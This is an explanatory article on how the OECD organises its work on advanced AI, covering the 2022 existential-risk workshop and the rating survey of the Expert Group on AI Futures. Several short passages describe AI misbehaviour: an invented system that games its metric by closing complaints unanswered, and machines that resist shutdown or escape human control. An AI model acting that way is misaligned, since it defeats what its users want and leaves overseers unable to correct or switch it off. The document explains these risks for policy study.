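# The OECD's foresight and risk-threshold work on advanced AI

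## What the OECD is and how it produces work on AI

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental organisation based in Paris with 38 member countries, most of them rich democracies. It dates from 1961 and deals with economic and social policy, including tax, trade, jobs, education and the statistics behind them. Its work on artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2016. Since 2022, a small part of that work has concerned what highly capable AI systems might do in future, which of their risks governments should prioritise, and at what point a system should count as too risky.

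To study advanced AI, OECD staff have held closed workshops, polled experts, run a public consultation, built scales of AI ability and written scenarios for 2030. Some of the experts they consulted worry about catastrophes, including the possibility that people lose control of AI systems. This is an unusual subject for an economic body. Some documents with the OECD's logo may have the agreement of dozens of governments, while others may give only the opinions of a few staff members.

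### An economic body with few means of compulsion

The European Union takes part in the OECD's work alongside the 38 members. The OECD's *Members and partners* page lists Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa as "Key Partners", which join policy discussions and statistical surveys without being members. Dumitrescu (2026) reported on 30 November, in *România ar putea deveni membră OCDE până la sfârșitul anului 2026*, that Romania could become the 39th member before the end of the year.

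Much of the OECD's influence comes from the information it publishes. Its staff produce more than 500 major reports and country surveys a year, according to the OECD's *How we work*. Internationally comparable figures let a government see where its neighbours do better. Peer review works on the same principle, with officials from member countries examining one another's policies and the OECD publishing the result.

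The OECD also sets standards, some of which are legally binding. A Decision of its governing Council binds every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation is not binding, but the notes published with the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe Recommendations as a "political commitment" that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. Countries that want to join the OECD face more pressure to follow Recommendations, because OECD committees compare each candidate's laws and practices with the organisation's legal instruments, including the non-binding ones.

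### From the Council to the experts

Each member country and the European Union has one representative on the Council, which the Secretary-General chairs. Ministers meet once a year. Below the Council, national officials do the detailed work in more than 300 committees and other bodies, according to the OECD's *Organisational structure* page. The Digital Policy Committee handles AI. In 2022 it created the OECD Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), whose delegates are mainly the officials responsible for AI policy in their own countries. Business, trade unions, civil society and the internet's technical community also send representatives. AIGO's mandate, as the OECD describes it, includes foresight work on AI.

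The Secretariat, a permanent staff of more than 3,500 across all subjects, does the research and drafting. It does not speak for governments, although readers and journalists often treat its papers as "the OECD's position".

Outside specialists advise the OECD through the OECD.AI Network of Experts, an informal network that dates from February 2020. Governments and stakeholder groups nominate members, and the Secretariat adds others to fill gaps in expertise. Members have no vote. One of the network's subject groups is the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures, announced in July 2023, which brings together researchers, company staff and officials. The Secretariat's AI team runs the group with the Strategic Foresight Unit, which does scenario and forecasting work in the Secretary-General's office. The OECD's description of the group provides for 90-minute meetings every six to eight weeks under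 the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it.

The development of the AI Recommendation shows how these parts work together. In May 2018 the Digital Policy Committee, then under an older name, agreed to form an expert group. More than 50 people from government, industry, unions, civil society, universities and the technical community met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and submitted a final document. The committee turned this into a draft Recommendation and approved it in mid-March, and the Council adopted it at ministerial level on 22 May 2019. Outside experts can evidently shape an OECD standard within a year, provided that a committee of governments takes up their work.

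The Recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles, which consist of five principles for everyone involved with AI (on inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability) and five recommendations to governments (on research, the wider AI ecosystem, regulation, skills and international co-operation). In June 2019, G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from them. The Council revised the Recommendation in 2023 and 2024.

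### The 2024 merger with GPAI

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) began in 2020 as a separate initiative of 14 countries and the European Union, with a secretariat hosted by the OECD. The hosting agreement was due to end in December 2023, and members failed to negotiate a new one. They extended the existing one by six months and asked a working group for options. The group proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging with the OECD's own AI work (GPAI, 2024). GPAI's Executive Council chose the merger in March 2024, and the two sides announced it at a summit in New Delhi on 3–4 July.

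The merged partnership kept the GPAI name. It has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The countries are the 38 OECD members and Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. All have equal rights in GPAI's discussions and decisions, whether or not they belong to the OECD. China, a leading developer of AI, belongs to neither the OECD nor GPAI.

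Since the merger AIGO has worked jointly with GPAI, and the main working body is a Plenary of all members that meets at least twice a year. A smaller Steering Group prepares its business, and a Council of ministers gives general direction. The concept note lays down the route for a paper:

1. The Secretariat drafts an outline with the relevant experts, in line with a work programme that the members have endorsed.
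2. The Steering Group comments on the outline, and then the Plenary does.
3. The Secretariat writes the full text in consultation with the experts.
4. The Plenary comments on the text, or approves and declassifies it. To declassify a document is to release it from the delegates' restricted files to the public.
5. The Secretariat publishes it with the GPAI and OECD logos.

The Plenary decides by consensus, so a single government can hold up a text at the fourth step. Experts give their views earlier, while the Secretariat is drafting, and their co-chairs attend the Plenary only as observers. Under the note, experts can also publish through projects outside the work programme. These projects receive no money from the partnership's budget and carry a separate brand, and members have three weeks to comment on each proposal.

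### How much authority a document carries

OECD texts on AI fall into roughly four levels of standing. A Recommendation has the most standing because governments adopt it in the Council. Ministerial declarations, such as the one from New Delhi in 2024, also express governments' own positions, though usually as general principles or long-term goals.

The Secretariat writes policy papers, and government delegates review them before release. According to a typical notice, the Digital Policy Committee "approved and declassified" the paper on 20 November 2025 and the Secretariat prepared it for publication. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (November 2024), the best-known OECD report on the future of AI, is labelled a "Policy paper". Delegates who approve a policy paper accept that it may appear under the OECD's name, but they do not promise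 that their governments will do what it proposes.

A working paper gives only its authors' views. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), contains the OECD's main set of AI scenarios. It opens with a notice that it "should not be reported as representing the official views of the OECD" or those of any OECD or GPAI member government. In the older Digital Economy Papers series, a committee officially declassifies policy reports, while working papers are "meant to share early knowledge", according to the series description printed with the OECD's *Harnessing the power of AI and emerging technologies*.

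In practice, the line is less sharp than these notices suggest. Hobbs and colleagues thank nine delegations for their comments, including those of Brazil, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, and their paper has a reference number in the delegates' document system. Governments therefore read and influenced the paper without taking responsibility for it. A paper with modest standing can also still be used. The scenarios contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of scientists, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page.

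Policy papers and working papers both appear in the OECD Artificial Intelligence Papers series, so they are easy to confuse. The author line is a fair guide to which is which. In the catalogue of RePEc, a bibliographic database for economics, the 2024 report on risks and benefits has "OECD" as its author, while the 2026 scenarios have six named people. The catalogue lists 57 papers in the series since 2023, most of them on subjects such as productivity, jobs, finance, health and education. Judging by the titles, only three are mainly about the future of AI itself.

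Meeting summaries and blog posts have the least authority. The Secretariat publishes a summary of each Expert Group meeting without attributing remarks to anyone, so a remark in one may reflect a widely held view or a single speaker's. The OECD.AI website carries a disclaimer that opinions are "solely those of the authors". The disclaimer appears even on the site's copy of the GPAI concept note, which GPAI's Executive Council had approved, so it alone is weak evidence of a text's standing.

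*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, an important study by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), reports an expert survey and public consultation that OECD staff ran with outside researchers. Three of its six authors worked for OECD.AI and the others for research centres in Britain. It came out as a white paper and fits none of the levels above neatly, but its authority is closest to that of a working paper.

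### Basic terms

Schuett and colleagues gave their respondents definitions that work well for the whole field. *Risk* is the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of ten deaths, but many people would regard the first as worse, and much of the argument about catastrophic risk is about how to weigh such cases. *Advanced AI* means highly capable AI models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Other writers use "frontier AI", "general-purpose AI" or "foundation models" for much the same thing.

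*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI at or above human level across a broad range of tasks. In the OECD's description of the Expert Group, AGI is the stage at which systems could exceed human-level intelligence, while other definitions require only that they match it.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. For example, a company might train a customer-service system to close as many complaints as possible. The system may learn to close them without answering them, which scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. The damage is limited as long as staff can notice this and retrain the system or switch it off. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, which makes misalignment far more dangerous.

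*Training compute* is the number of calculations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, as it processes a large body of data. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. At four times a year, compute grows about a thousandfold in five years. Regulators like the measure because it is a number they can check, but it is only an indirect indicator of what a model can do.

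### Main outputs, 2022–2026

- **February 2022:** framework for classifying AI systems, which the OECD includes in the timeline of its AI work.
- **March 2023:** notes of a closed expert workshop on emerging AI risks, from the OECD (2023).
- **July–November 2023:** first three meetings of the Expert Group, with summaries on the OECD's *AI Futures* page.
- **May 2024:** revised Recommendation on AI, adopted by the Council.
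- **2024:** chapter on the future of AI in the *Digital Economy Outlook 2024*, from the OECD (2024).
- **July–September 2024:** public consultation on risk thresholds, which opened on 26 July according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation.
- **October 2024:** informal discussion of the futures of global AI governance in the Global Strategy Group, described by the OECD (2024).
- **14 November 2024:** the OECD policy paper on future AI risks, benefits and policy imperatives.
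- **2025:** *Steering AI's future*, on anticipatory governance, and a working paper on measuring national cloud compute, both in the RePEc catalogue.
- **June 2025:** AI Capability Indicators, in beta form.
- **29 August 2025:** white paper on the thresholds survey by Schuett and colleagues.
- **3 February 2026:** working paper with four scenarios to 2030 by Hobbs and colleagues.

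## How existential risk reached the OECD, 2022–2023

An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Common examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and AI that escapes human control. By October 2022 the OECD had a project with "existential risks" in its title, and by July 2023 a post on its AI website mentioned human extinction as one end of the range of outcomes experts expected from AI.

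### The existential-risks project

The Strategic Foresight Unit ran the project, Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks, as a "horizontal" initiative, the OECD's term for work that several directorates share. The subject had already come up that year. The OECD counts a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on "AI by 2032", held on 11 January 2022, as the first of its discussions on AI futures. In June 2022, four months before the better-known expert workshop of October, the Unit helped the High Level Risk Forum, a meeting of national officials who plan for disasters, run a workshop on the risks of AI and synthetic biology. The workshop included a table-top exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis, according to the OECD's *Emerging Critical Risks* (2023), the agenda of a later Forum meeting.

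Hamish Hobbs, who led the project, came from outside the OECD. His staff profile at Longview Philanthropy, which guides donors on where to give, describes him as an adviser there and as "embedded within" the Unit. His task was to work out how the OECD could help governments manage long-term, extreme risks. He had earlier been a research scholar at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and had advised the Australian prime minister and the UK government's Office for AI. The Org, an online staff directory, dates his OECD role to November 2021, which suggests that the work began around the end of that year.

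Philanthropy paid for at least part of Longview's collaboration with the OECD on policies that could reduce existential risks from AI. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, recommended a grant of €720,000 (about $770,000) for it, titled "AI Policy Development at the OECD". Open Philanthropy's published list of grants to Longview shows this grant directly above one for a 2023 event. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, so the grant probably came too late to pay for the October 2022 workshop. It also covers only Longview's side of the collaboration, and the OECD may have spent money of its own.

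The word "existential" later dropped out of the title. The OECD's *Anticipating and managing emerging global transformations* describes an initiative run by the same unit and focused on AI and biotechnology. *Hamish Hobbs*, a profile published by the AI governance research centre GovAI, names him as the initiative's leader. The two titles almost certainly belong to one project, although this is an inference from the wording and the people involved. The new title is also broader, since a transformation can be for the better, and the OECD's description gives benefits as much space as risks. Committees of member governments oversee the initiative's output.

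The main product for AI was the Expert Group, but the Unit also supported the High Level Risk Forum's work on "emerging critical risks". These are new risks, or familiar ones in unfamiliar conditions, whose likelihood and consequences are poorly understood. The OECD's *Framework on management of emerging critical risks* sets out seven steps, from identifying a risk and sharing information to running exercises and adapting plans. Its catalogue keywords include "existential risk", but its abstract uses the milder "emerging critical risks". A related paper, *Mapping emerging critical risks* (Polchar and Santamaria, 2024), lists the misuse of AI alongside climate change, resource shortages and cyberattacks. The milder term had a practical advantage because governments had already adopted a Recommendation on the Governance of Critical Risks, so extreme risks from AI could come under an existing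 standard and the officials who work with it.

### The closed workshop of 20 October 2022

Six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the OECD's AI Unit and Strategic Foresight Unit held a closed session with 11 specialists and nine OECD staff under the Chatham House Rule. The OECD later published notes with a list of participants.

Four of the 11 worked for leading AI companies: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI; and Joslyn Barnhart and Rohin Shah, research scientists at DeepMind. Five came from organisations largely concerned with long-term or extreme risks: Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Ben Garfinkel of the Future of Humanity Institute, and Hobbs, whom the OECD listed under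 Longview. Helen Toner came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and Conrad Tucker was an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University. No national government, trade union or consumer group took part, and all the outside organisations were American or British.

Participants first discussed technical milestones. They expected an important step towards AGI when developers combined foundation models with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding desirable actions, and let the result act in the world, for example on the internet. Such "agents" could edit documents and write to people for their users, but might also do things their users had not intended. Agents of this kind are now ordinary products, so the group picked the right milestone. It was less confident about forecasting in general, warning that forecasters mostly extended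 current trends even though breakthroughs in hardware and software had repeatedly changed the course of AI unexpectedly.

They also thought that safety problems in existing systems were small versions of the problems AGI researchers worried about. Their example was "reward hacking", in which a system exploits a mistake in how its designers score it, as the complaint-closing system described earlier does. Developers had no robust method for making a system's outputs match its user's goals, let alone broader human values.

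On the main question, participants agreed that future AI could produce critical risks, "including potential existential risks", and that governments should pay attention to them. They thought that narrow systems as well as general ones could pose such risks. Because many of the risks grow steadily with the capability and use of AI, they argued, governments should act before the risks escalate. They named seven developments that could lead to wider harm:

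- AI in weapons, particularly cyberweapons, and the delegation of life-or-death decisions to systems that people cannot interpret well enough
- mass persuasion and manipulation by systems that seem human
- job losses, possibly worse among well-paid workers such as programmers than among the low-paid
- unreliable AI in critical infrastructure, such as chemical or nuclear plants
- governments and companies using AI to profile, manipulate or censor people
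- people relying too much on flawed systems, because humans tend to trust a machine's recommendation
- AI-generated text lowering the quality of online data, on which developers then train further systems.

Loss of control is missing from this list, although the discussion of alignment and AGI came close to it. Several of the seven developments, such as worse translation data, are serious but not existential. The notes also contain no step-by-step argument connecting any of them to an existential catastrophe. One of the closing takeaways is that there was "very little understanding of how significant AI risks are".

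The participants wanted the OECD to become an "independent, neutral, apolitical authority" that gathers information on AI, assesses current and future risks, and recommends ways to reduce them. They praised its existing work on computing capacity, the classification of AI systems and the tracking of AI incidents. They suggested that it develop standards for safety, assurance (evidence that a system works as intended) and deployment, including standards for governments' own use of AI, and that the OECD and others look for funding to do more. They also said governments should deal with the concentration of power in a few AI companies before it led to unaccountable decisions and rushed policymaking. This last recommendation is notable because more than a third of the outside participants worked for such companies, though the Chatham House Rule prevents disclosure of who supported it.

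The workshop is good evidence that knowledgeable people, including staff of three leading developers, took certain arguments seriously before the public excitement over ChatGPT, but it is poor evidence of what AI experts in general thought. The organisers chose the participants, most of whom already worked on extreme risks or at the companies building the technology, so their agreement that such risks deserve attention was largely predictable. The notes don't record how many participants supported each point, or how strongly. In a comment under the list of participants, the OECD openly described the meeting as an "initial scoping discussion" among experts focused on long-term risks and promised broader input in future workshops.

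### The route through AI and work

The OECD's programme on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills (AI-WIPS), which was already running, was one source of that broader input. It studies what AI does to labour markets, training and social policy, and the German federal government finances it, according to the OECD's review of German AI policy. Most of the publications the OECD lists for it cover conventional economic subjects, such as which firms use AI and which skills employers ask for. But the German labour ministry also had an AI Observatory, launched in March 2020, whose tasks included building scenarios. The ministry supported AI-WIPS work on the medium- and long-term direction of AI, and OECD staff presented this foresight work at the October workshop alongside the existential-risks project.

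The programme's conference of March 2023 brought the subject to a much larger audience. The agenda (OECD, 2023) introduced the opening session by mentioning the risks of AI to society, "even existential ones". The keynote speaker was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. He warned against deploying machines worldwide when people do not understand how they work internally, cannot predict what they can do, and do not know whether they have goals of their own.

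Two days later a panel discussed AI over the next decade and beyond, including the possible arrival of AGI. The OECD's *AI Foresight* (2023) lists the speakers' main risks as opaque systems, public misconceptions about what AI can do, the alignment problem, a race between companies and governments, growing inequality, and failures that spread from one connected system to another. Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum linked the race to a present-day harm, with companies exploiting patients' data as they compete to build the best model. According to the summary, the remedy is to slow down. Michael Schönstein of the German labour ministry expected AI to favour highly skilled workers and widen existing gaps. The October group, by contrast, had worried that programmers and other well-paid workers might be the first to lose their jobs.

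The panel settled on alignment and the avoidance of "perilous races" as policy priorities. Although the conference was about work, its conclusions closely resembled those of the October specialists. This was not independent confirmation, because Hobbs took part in both groups and each included someone from DeepMind. The German programme added a government sponsor, people from outside the field of extreme risk, and a link to jobs and inequality, which economic ministries already dealt with. Dixon and Nicklas Lundblad of DeepMind also criticised the dominance of expert teams from the "Global North", a criticism that applies to the October list as well.

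The G7 gave a further push by asking the OECD to contribute to the Hiroshima AI Process, its new international discussions on AI. Under this mandate, the OECD held an online roundtable on generative AI on 31 May 2023. The OECD's *Generative AI Expert Meeting May 2023 Summary* (2023) lists the participants as the new Expert Group's co-chairs and candidate members, together with OECD staff. The group's first substantial job therefore concerned AI systems already in use.

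### AGI in the concept note of July 2023

The OECD's clearest early statement on AGI is in the concept note it issued for the Expert Group. According to the note, views differ on whether and when AGI will arrive, but experts broadly agree that it should be "planned for, and its risks mitigated well ahead of its development". These positions are compatible, since a government can prepare for a flood it thinks unlikely, and preparation makes particular sense if the damage would be hard to reverse.

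The claim of "broad consensus" is harder to accept. The note cites no survey and does not identify the experts. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 1 Summary* (2023) reports that when the group first met, on 13 July 2023, its members disagreed about the potential for AGI, its possible effects, including existential risks, and how much attention such distant questions deserved next to the present harms of narrow AI. Some members also saw a tendency to regulate too early on the basis of hypothetical harms. Someone who thinks AGI is a distraction might still agree that governments should plan for it a little, but the note goes further and calls for mitigation well in advance.

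The co-chairs announced the group in a post that the OECD published the day before the meeting. They wrote that expert views of AI's future range from "a golden age of humanity to an extinction-level risk". A table in the post lists six possible benefits and six risks, without ranking the risks or giving probabilities. The risks include "Inability to control superhuman intelligence", extreme concentrations of power, cyberweapons and large-scale disinformation. The post carries the website's usual disclaimer and the concept note described the group as informal, so neither text committed any government to a view of AGI.

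### Whether a narrow circle set the agenda

A critic could make a fairly strong case from this history. A philanthropic organisation supplied the project's leader, a grant-maker worried about AI catastrophe supported the leader's work, and the first expert workshop drew mainly on a small field. *Global existential risks* (2023), a paper on existential risk in general by Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight office, traces part of the idea's momentum to famous founders, technology billionaires and effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good. It argues that the debate is ultimately about how governments should divide limited attention and money among threats that differ in likelihood and distance in time. People who choose which distant threats an international organisation studies have some influence over that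 division, even if everything they write is accurate.

Some of the same people were also involved at several stages. Duncan Cass-Beggs headed the Strategic Foresight Unit from 2016 to 2022 and helped to introduce the October workshop. In May 2023, by then a former OECD official, he moderated a session listed in Policy Horizons Canada's *Existential risks* (2023). He then took charge of the Global AI Risks Initiative at a Canadian think tank, according to the OECD's *Duncan Cass-Beggs*, which also lists him as a member of the Expert Group. Hobbs moved further into the OECD. The acknowledgements of a report by Polchar and Santamaria list him as a policy analyst in the Unit, and he is the first author of the 2026 scenarios. These moves help to explain how the subject survived from one stage to the next. Such moves are common between think tanks and international organisations, and there is nothing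 improper in them.

In the OECD's defence, it soon brought in a wider range of people, as the October notes had promised. Seven of the 11 outside specialists attended the Expert Group's first meeting, where they were a small minority. The group had 54 members from at least 21 countries. The meeting included people from Access Now, the AI Now Institute and the World Privacy Forum, which focus on rights and the present effects of technology. Officials from Germany, Israel, Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Commission also attended. The government delegates in AIGO had commented on the group's aims beforehand. The members agreed to respect differing views and not to force a consensus.

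This defence is only partial, because new members of a group can't undo the choice of its subject. Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, Holden Karnofsky, also attended the first meeting. But the evidence is a poor fit for the simplest version of the objection, that a closed workshop slipped loss of control into the OECD's work. The October list of dangers left out loss of control, and the July post that named it came from three co-chairs, one of them an official in the German labour ministry. A small circle did much to put extreme risks on the agenda. The survey that the OECD began in August 2023, mentioned in its *Expert Group on AI Futures Meeting 2 Summary* (2024), is a better guide than any list of participants to how far that circle shaped the larger group's views.

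## Who sat on the Expert Group on AI Futures and how it rated risks

In August 2023, a month after its first meeting, the Expert Group on AI Futures began rating 131 possible benefits, risks and policies on two scales from 0 to 10. The OECD drew on these ratings for the ten priority risks in its 2024 report. The list that governments later read therefore depended partly on who belonged to the group and how the OECD worded the scales.

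### The members

The group had three co-chairs. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, is known for arguing that a capable machine might resist being switched off because it could not reach its goal once it was off. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein ran strategic foresight at the German labour ministry when the group began, and by September 2023 he headed general digital policy at the Federal Chancellery. The three became co-chairs shortly after the March 2023 conference on AI and work (OECD, 2023). They and OECD staff chose the members over the following months.

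In the OECD's announcement, the co-chairs wrote that they had looked for variety in gender, geography, subject, technical or policy experience, and "positions on current debates in the AI community". If organisers deliberately invite people from both sides of a dispute, the average rating on the disputed point depends partly on how many they invited from each side, so it is not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

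The OECD's published list of participants in the first meeting has 54 names, including four OECD staff. Among the other 50 participants, 18 worked for think tanks, foundations, professional associations and other non-profit bodies, 16 for universities or research institutes, nine for companies, and six for national governments or the European Commission, and one was independent. A few could fit more than one category. The companies included OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Sony. No trade union appears on the list, although the OECD had counted job losses among the risks of AI since the 2022 workshop.

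About nine in ten of the outside participants worked in Europe or North America. Three worked for Japanese organisations, one for an Israeli organisation and one for an Australian one, and nobody worked for an organisation based in Africa, Latin America, China or India. Their employers were in about a dozen countries, so the OECD's figure of "at least 21 countries" for the whole group presumably counts nationalities or includes members who did not attend. About a third of the members were women, a share the OECD said it would try to raise.

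The group had more than 65 members by June 2024, but the OECD lists 37 people, including its own staff, as attending the September 2023 meeting where members discussed the first survey results. None of those listed was from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, though employees of those companies may still have filled in the survey.

### Working methods

The OECD had planned a 90-minute meeting every six to eight weeks, but the group met about every twelve weeks on average, with the fifth meeting in late June 2024. The September 2023 meeting had two sessions with the same agenda, to suit different time zones. Between meetings, members reviewed drafts and answered questionnaires. The Chatham House Rule applied throughout.

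A 90-minute meeting shared equally among 65 people gives each less than a minute and a half to speak. According to the OECD, several members raised this problem in June 2024 and suggested smaller sub-groups on particular topics. The group was still meeting in March 2025, when the OECD put "deep dives" on AI capabilities and AI agents on its agenda.

In comments to a United Nations advisory body on AI, the OECD (2024) presented the informal group as an established resource. It said the group's mandate was "explicitly to conduct horizon scanning" of AI risks that cross borders, as well as to build scenarios and identify solutions, and suggested that a UN official could join. AIGO considered these comments at two meetings before the OECD sent them, but this did not commit governments to anything the expert group's members concluded.

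### From earlier meetings to 131 items

The survey supported the second of five planned steps. Members would first take stock of possible risks, benefits and policies, then decide which mattered most, develop scenarios for those, look for gaps in governance and finally make recommendations to governments.

OECD staff drew the first risks, benefits and solutions for the list from published research and from events they had held before the group existed. These events included the closed workshop of October 2022, a forum on generative AI and foresight in April 2023 and the expert roundtable in May. In July 2023, staff told members about a possible questionnaire. Members then commented on draft items in their own time, in what the OECD calls a "brainstorming and validation exercise". The final list had 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions.

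In its notes on the small October 2022 workshop, the OECD (2023) listed the "absence of robust methods to ensure alignment" of AI systems' outputs among the current challenges. A year later, the survey of the larger group included an item in nearly the same words, and members rated it among the most important risks, according to the OECD's *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024). The workshop's specialists thus had some influence on the survey questions, but much less on the answers, since most members of the group had not been at the workshop and could give any item a zero.

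Rating the survey's 131 items on two scales takes 262 judgements, or almost an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. Some members told the OECD that it might have to shorten the survey before using it with a wider audience. Fatigue is a plausible source of error, because someone is unlikely to think as hard about the two-hundredth rating as about the tenth.

By June 2024 the OECD was counting 38 risks and 66 policy options, while the number of benefits remained at 21. It had probably merged overlapping items. That was sensible, but if it happened after the vote, someone had to decide how to score each merged risk.

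### The two scales

For importance, the OECD asked members how important it was that governments focus on an item, and told them to weigh the size of its possible effects together with their probability. For actionability, it asked how far a group of like-minded countries could make a significant difference, "assuming that political will exists". Members could think about feasibility, complexity, technology and money, and the OECD suggested a horizon of 10 to 20 years. It described the points on the scales roughly as follows:

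| Rating | Importance | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Of no importance to governments | Governments can do nothing meaningful, even together |
| 2 | Of marginal importance | |
| 4 | Somewhat important | |
| 5 | | Governments have some influence, but success may be partial or uncertain, or need unusual resources or global collaboration |
| 6 | Important, but not among the most important issues | |
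| 8 | Among the most important issues | |
| 10 | The most important issue | Like-minded governments are nearly certain to succeed almost completely by themselves |

Anchors like these are useful because two people with the same view might otherwise score an item 7 and 9. But people can still interpret the anchors differently. Taken literally, an 8 for importance means that an item is among the most important issues governments face, alongside war and climate change. A member who read it that way would give lower scores than one who compared each item only with other AI issues, even if the two agreed about everything else.

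The word "governments" also matters, because someone who thinks a risk is grave but believes companies or engineers should deal with it might give it a modest score. A low importance rating therefore does not always mean the rater thought the harm was small or unlikely.

### Averages, disagreement and the four quadrants

The OECD also measured disagreement by calculating the variance of the ratings for each item, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In an invented example, five members rate one risk 9, 9, 8, 8 and 8, and another 10, 10, 10, 6 and 6. Both risks have a mean of 8.4, but the variance is 0.24 for the first and 3.84 for the second, because the second set of ratings is more spread out.

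Ranking by mean would make the two risks look equal, even though all five members rated the first among the most important issues or close to it, and two of the five did not rate the second that highly. A deeper split makes the mean misleading. Ratings of 10, 10, 10, 0 and 0 average 6, which on the OECD's scale means "important, but not among the most important", a view that none of the five holds. Loss of control seems to have been such a case, since the OECD reported that respondents rated it both among the most and among the least important risks.

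Variance measures how much the experts disagreed, but it doesn't show who disagreed. Readers would learn more if they knew whether the low scores for a risk came mainly from, say, company staff or campaigners concerned with present harms.

The OECD then plotted each item by its two mean scores, which gave four quadrants. It later renamed three of them:

- High importance and high actionability: "low-hanging fruit", later "policy opportunities".
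- High importance and low actionability: "dedicated attention needed", later "heightened attention needed".
- Low importance and high actionability: "nice to haves".
- Low importance and low actionability: "not worth it", later "not high priority".

The new names are more diplomatic, and the first is also more accurate, because preventing a major risk is rarely low-hanging fruit, even when governments have the means to do it. Some members also worried that readers would take a low actionability score to mean that an item was low priority. The Secretariat replied that it would explain the term more clearly in its reports.

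### How the top tens came about

The OECD presented early results in September 2023 but left them out of the published summary because answers were still arriving and some items might change quadrant. It planned to publish the final results in two reports, one on risks and benefits and the other on solutions. The OECD's November 2024 report covers ten priority risks, ten priority benefits and ten priority solutions.

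The main clue to how the ten were picked is the OECD's June 2024 description of the draft as prioritising the "top 10 most important items each" of benefits, risks and policy options. This suggests a ranking by importance alone. For its scenario exercise, the Secretariat had used a stricter filter, starting with the top 20% of items by importance and keeping only those in the top half for actionability. That filter would remove a grave risk that governments can do little about, whereas a ranking by importance would keep it.

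The experts' ratings set the report's priorities, but the text could still change. Members commented on the draft, the Secretariat incorporated their remarks, and the draft then went to AIGO for review, where government delegates could ask for changes.

Neither the September summary nor the OECD's 2024 chapter on the future of AI, which cites the survey, gives the number of respondents. The group had 54 members when it began and somewhat more than 65 a year later, which limits how many could have responded. With so few people, small differences in rank mean very little. If 40 members answered and the tenth risk's average score was 0.1 points higher than the eleventh's, a single member could erase the difference by lowering their score for the tenth risk from 8 to 4.

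### Weak points in the questions

A single score that combines probability and magnitude hides why a member chose it. One member may think that AI has a 1% chance of escaping human control, with irreversible results. Another may think an escape quite likely but expect engineers to contain it. Both could rate the risk at 7, although the first would want governments to take strong precautions against a rare disaster and the second would want them to prepare for frequent, manageable incidents. Separate questions would have shown the difference but made the survey even longer. A single number was a reasonable compromise for a first sorting of 43 risks, but it is a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on any one of them.

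The assumption of political will is harder to defend. It separates what governments could do from what they currently want to do, and officials may find it useful to know when only their own reluctance is stopping a policy. But political will is often what AI policy lacks most, as countries hope to gain from moving faster than their rivals. The question also covers only like-minded countries, so a policy could score well even if China, which is outside both the OECD and GPAI, ignored it. The scale only partly accounts for this, with a middling score suggested for policies that need a high level of global collaboration to succeed.

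In September 2023, members also objected that the survey covered the impact of AI much more than how fast it would arrive, although societies can adapt far better to a gradual change than to a sudden one of the same size. The Secretariat answered that later forecasting work would deal with time horizons. Members added that a technology's impact depends on how well people and institutions learn to handle it, and some wanted separate ratings for funding and for adoption by businesses, cities and communities. The OECD's summary includes no reply to the last two points.

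The most damaging criticism came from some members who thought that people give higher scores to what they already know. They said "AI safety" was something one could grasp, which might explain the stronger responses in that area. They saw the same bias in the slightly higher importance that members gave to risks than to benefits. If they were right, the survey partly measured how familiar each idea was, a serious fault in an exercise meant to look ahead. The Secretariat said that future work would narrow its focus and use hypothetical scenarios to ground people's thinking. That might help later discussions, but it could not correct the existing scores.

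This criticism makes it harder to tell whether a small circle had pushed extreme risks up the agenda. Safety items may have scored highly because the arguments had persuaded a broader group, or because by late 2023, after a year of publicity about ChatGPT and the dangers of AI, everybody had heard them.

### Comparison with a Delphi study

The Delphi method is a common alternative for this kind of work. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers, often with the reasons for them, and then revise their own. After two or more rounds, the remaining disagreement is more likely to reflect real differences of judgement than misread questions or facts that some experts did not know.

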